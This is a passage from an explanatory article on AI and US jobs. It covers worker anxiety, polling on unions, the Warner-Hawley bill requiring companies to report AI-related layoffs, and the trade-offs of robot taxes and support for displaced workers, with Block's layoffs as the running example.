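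Makridis followed the same workers over time and found them 4.1 percentage points more likely to be job hunting when they thought technology might eliminate their job. They were also less engaged and more burnt out then. This method rules out differences in personality between workers as the explanation, but an employer in trouble could make its staff both fear for their jobs and look elsewhere.

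Many of these people may look for new jobs without leaving their current ones. People's expectations of finding a new job after losing one were at a record low in December 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *New York Fed* (2026). Those expectations fell again in February, when people also thought they were less likely to quit. This is one way AI could slow hiring without layoffs, since workers who stay in their jobs leave fewer vacancies for others.

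A March survey by Jobs for the Future, a nonprofit that promotes workforce training, found that workers were growing more anxious about AI and that employers were giving them too little training or guidance (Reese, 2026, *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren't Preparing Employees*).

Union membership hasn't grown either. In Gallup's August poll, 9 percent of adults belonged to a union, the same as in 2025. Support for unions is high, and 47 percent of adults want them to have more influence, compared with 43 percent in 2023. But that share was already rising before ChatGPT, from 25 percent in 2009 to 39 percent in 2018, so AI can explain at most a small part of the increase.

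### Making employers report AI layoffs

Voters in both parties want the government to act. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, eight in ten said protecting American workers should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. People who want workers protected may also disagree about whether to tax layoffs or pay for retraining.

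Members of Congress had begun introducing bills on AI and jobs before Block announced its layoffs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six such bills introduced between mid-March 2025 and mid-March 2026. Of these, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) deals most directly with layoffs. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it on 5 November 2025.

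The Warner-Hawley bill would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, the reports would be quarterly and would also cover workers hired or retrained because of AI and positions left unfilled because of automation. Counting unfilled positions would be an improvement because Challenger's and Goldman's totals leave them out.

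The Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, and Machine Herald reports that it had not reached a floor vote by late April. At the start of August, the law firm Steptoe's selective list of federal AI legislation (2026) included only one enacted law, which deals with intimate images shared without consent. If Congress doesn't pass the jobs bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

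The bill could also meet resistance from the White House. Urwin (2025), in *Is AI Actually Killing Jobs?*, notes that the bill may conflict with President Trump's support for AI. Reporting alone wouldn't stop companies from using AI, but bad publicity might make some more cautious.

New York State took a simpler approach in March 2025, when it added a question about AI and automation to the form that employers file before mass layoffs. Answering takes almost no effort, but the state still relies on employers to decide whether AI was a cause.

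The main weakness of any reporting rule is that the total depends on how the rule defines an AI job cut. If Block had to report every cut in which AI played a part, it could list all 4,000 jobs. If it had to report only jobs whose work AI had already taken over, the true number might be a few hundred or fewer. An official total could wrongly attribute many ordinary cuts to AI, and people would probably trust it more than Challenger's count. Regulators would learn more by asking which jobs a company cut and who or what now does the work.

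### Taxes, delays and help for displaced workers

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines, with the money going to the people affected. Such a tax would make the labels matter much more. At $30,000 a job, the rate in the example based on Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, Block would have paid $120 million for 4,000 jobs. Block expected the layoffs to save that much in less than two months, so the tax probably would not have stopped Dorsey from making the cuts.

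A tax on AI layoffs alone might have changed Dorsey's explanation, however, because Block could have saved $120 million by blaming over-hiring, which he had admitted anyway. The tax in the model avoids this problem because it applies to each automated task, whatever the company says about layoffs. But tax inspectors would then have to decide what counts as a task and whether a person would otherwise have done it.

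Taxing layoffs could also slow useful changes. If AI lets an insurer settle claims faster and more cheaply, a tax on the jobs it replaces would keep some of the savings from reaching customers. Employers that expect to pay a tax on layoffs may also hire fewer people, which would hurt young applicants most. The case for a tax is therefore stronger if layoffs reduce other companies' sales in the way Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, but there is little sign of that so far.

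A notice period longer than the WARN law's 60 days would give workers more time to find a job while they are still being paid, and would help most at companies that offer little severance. It would not help applicants who lose out because a company has stopped hiring.

Support for displaced workers is easier to run if it doesn't depend on why they lost their jobs. Laid-off workers can already claim unemployment benefits whether their employer blames AI or weak sales. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that dates from 1962, offered retraining and income support only if officials found that foreign trade had contributed to the job losses. A similar programme for AI would require officials to decide whether AI had contributed to each layoff, which Dorsey and his critics dispute in Block's case, and workers would have to wait for help in the meantime.
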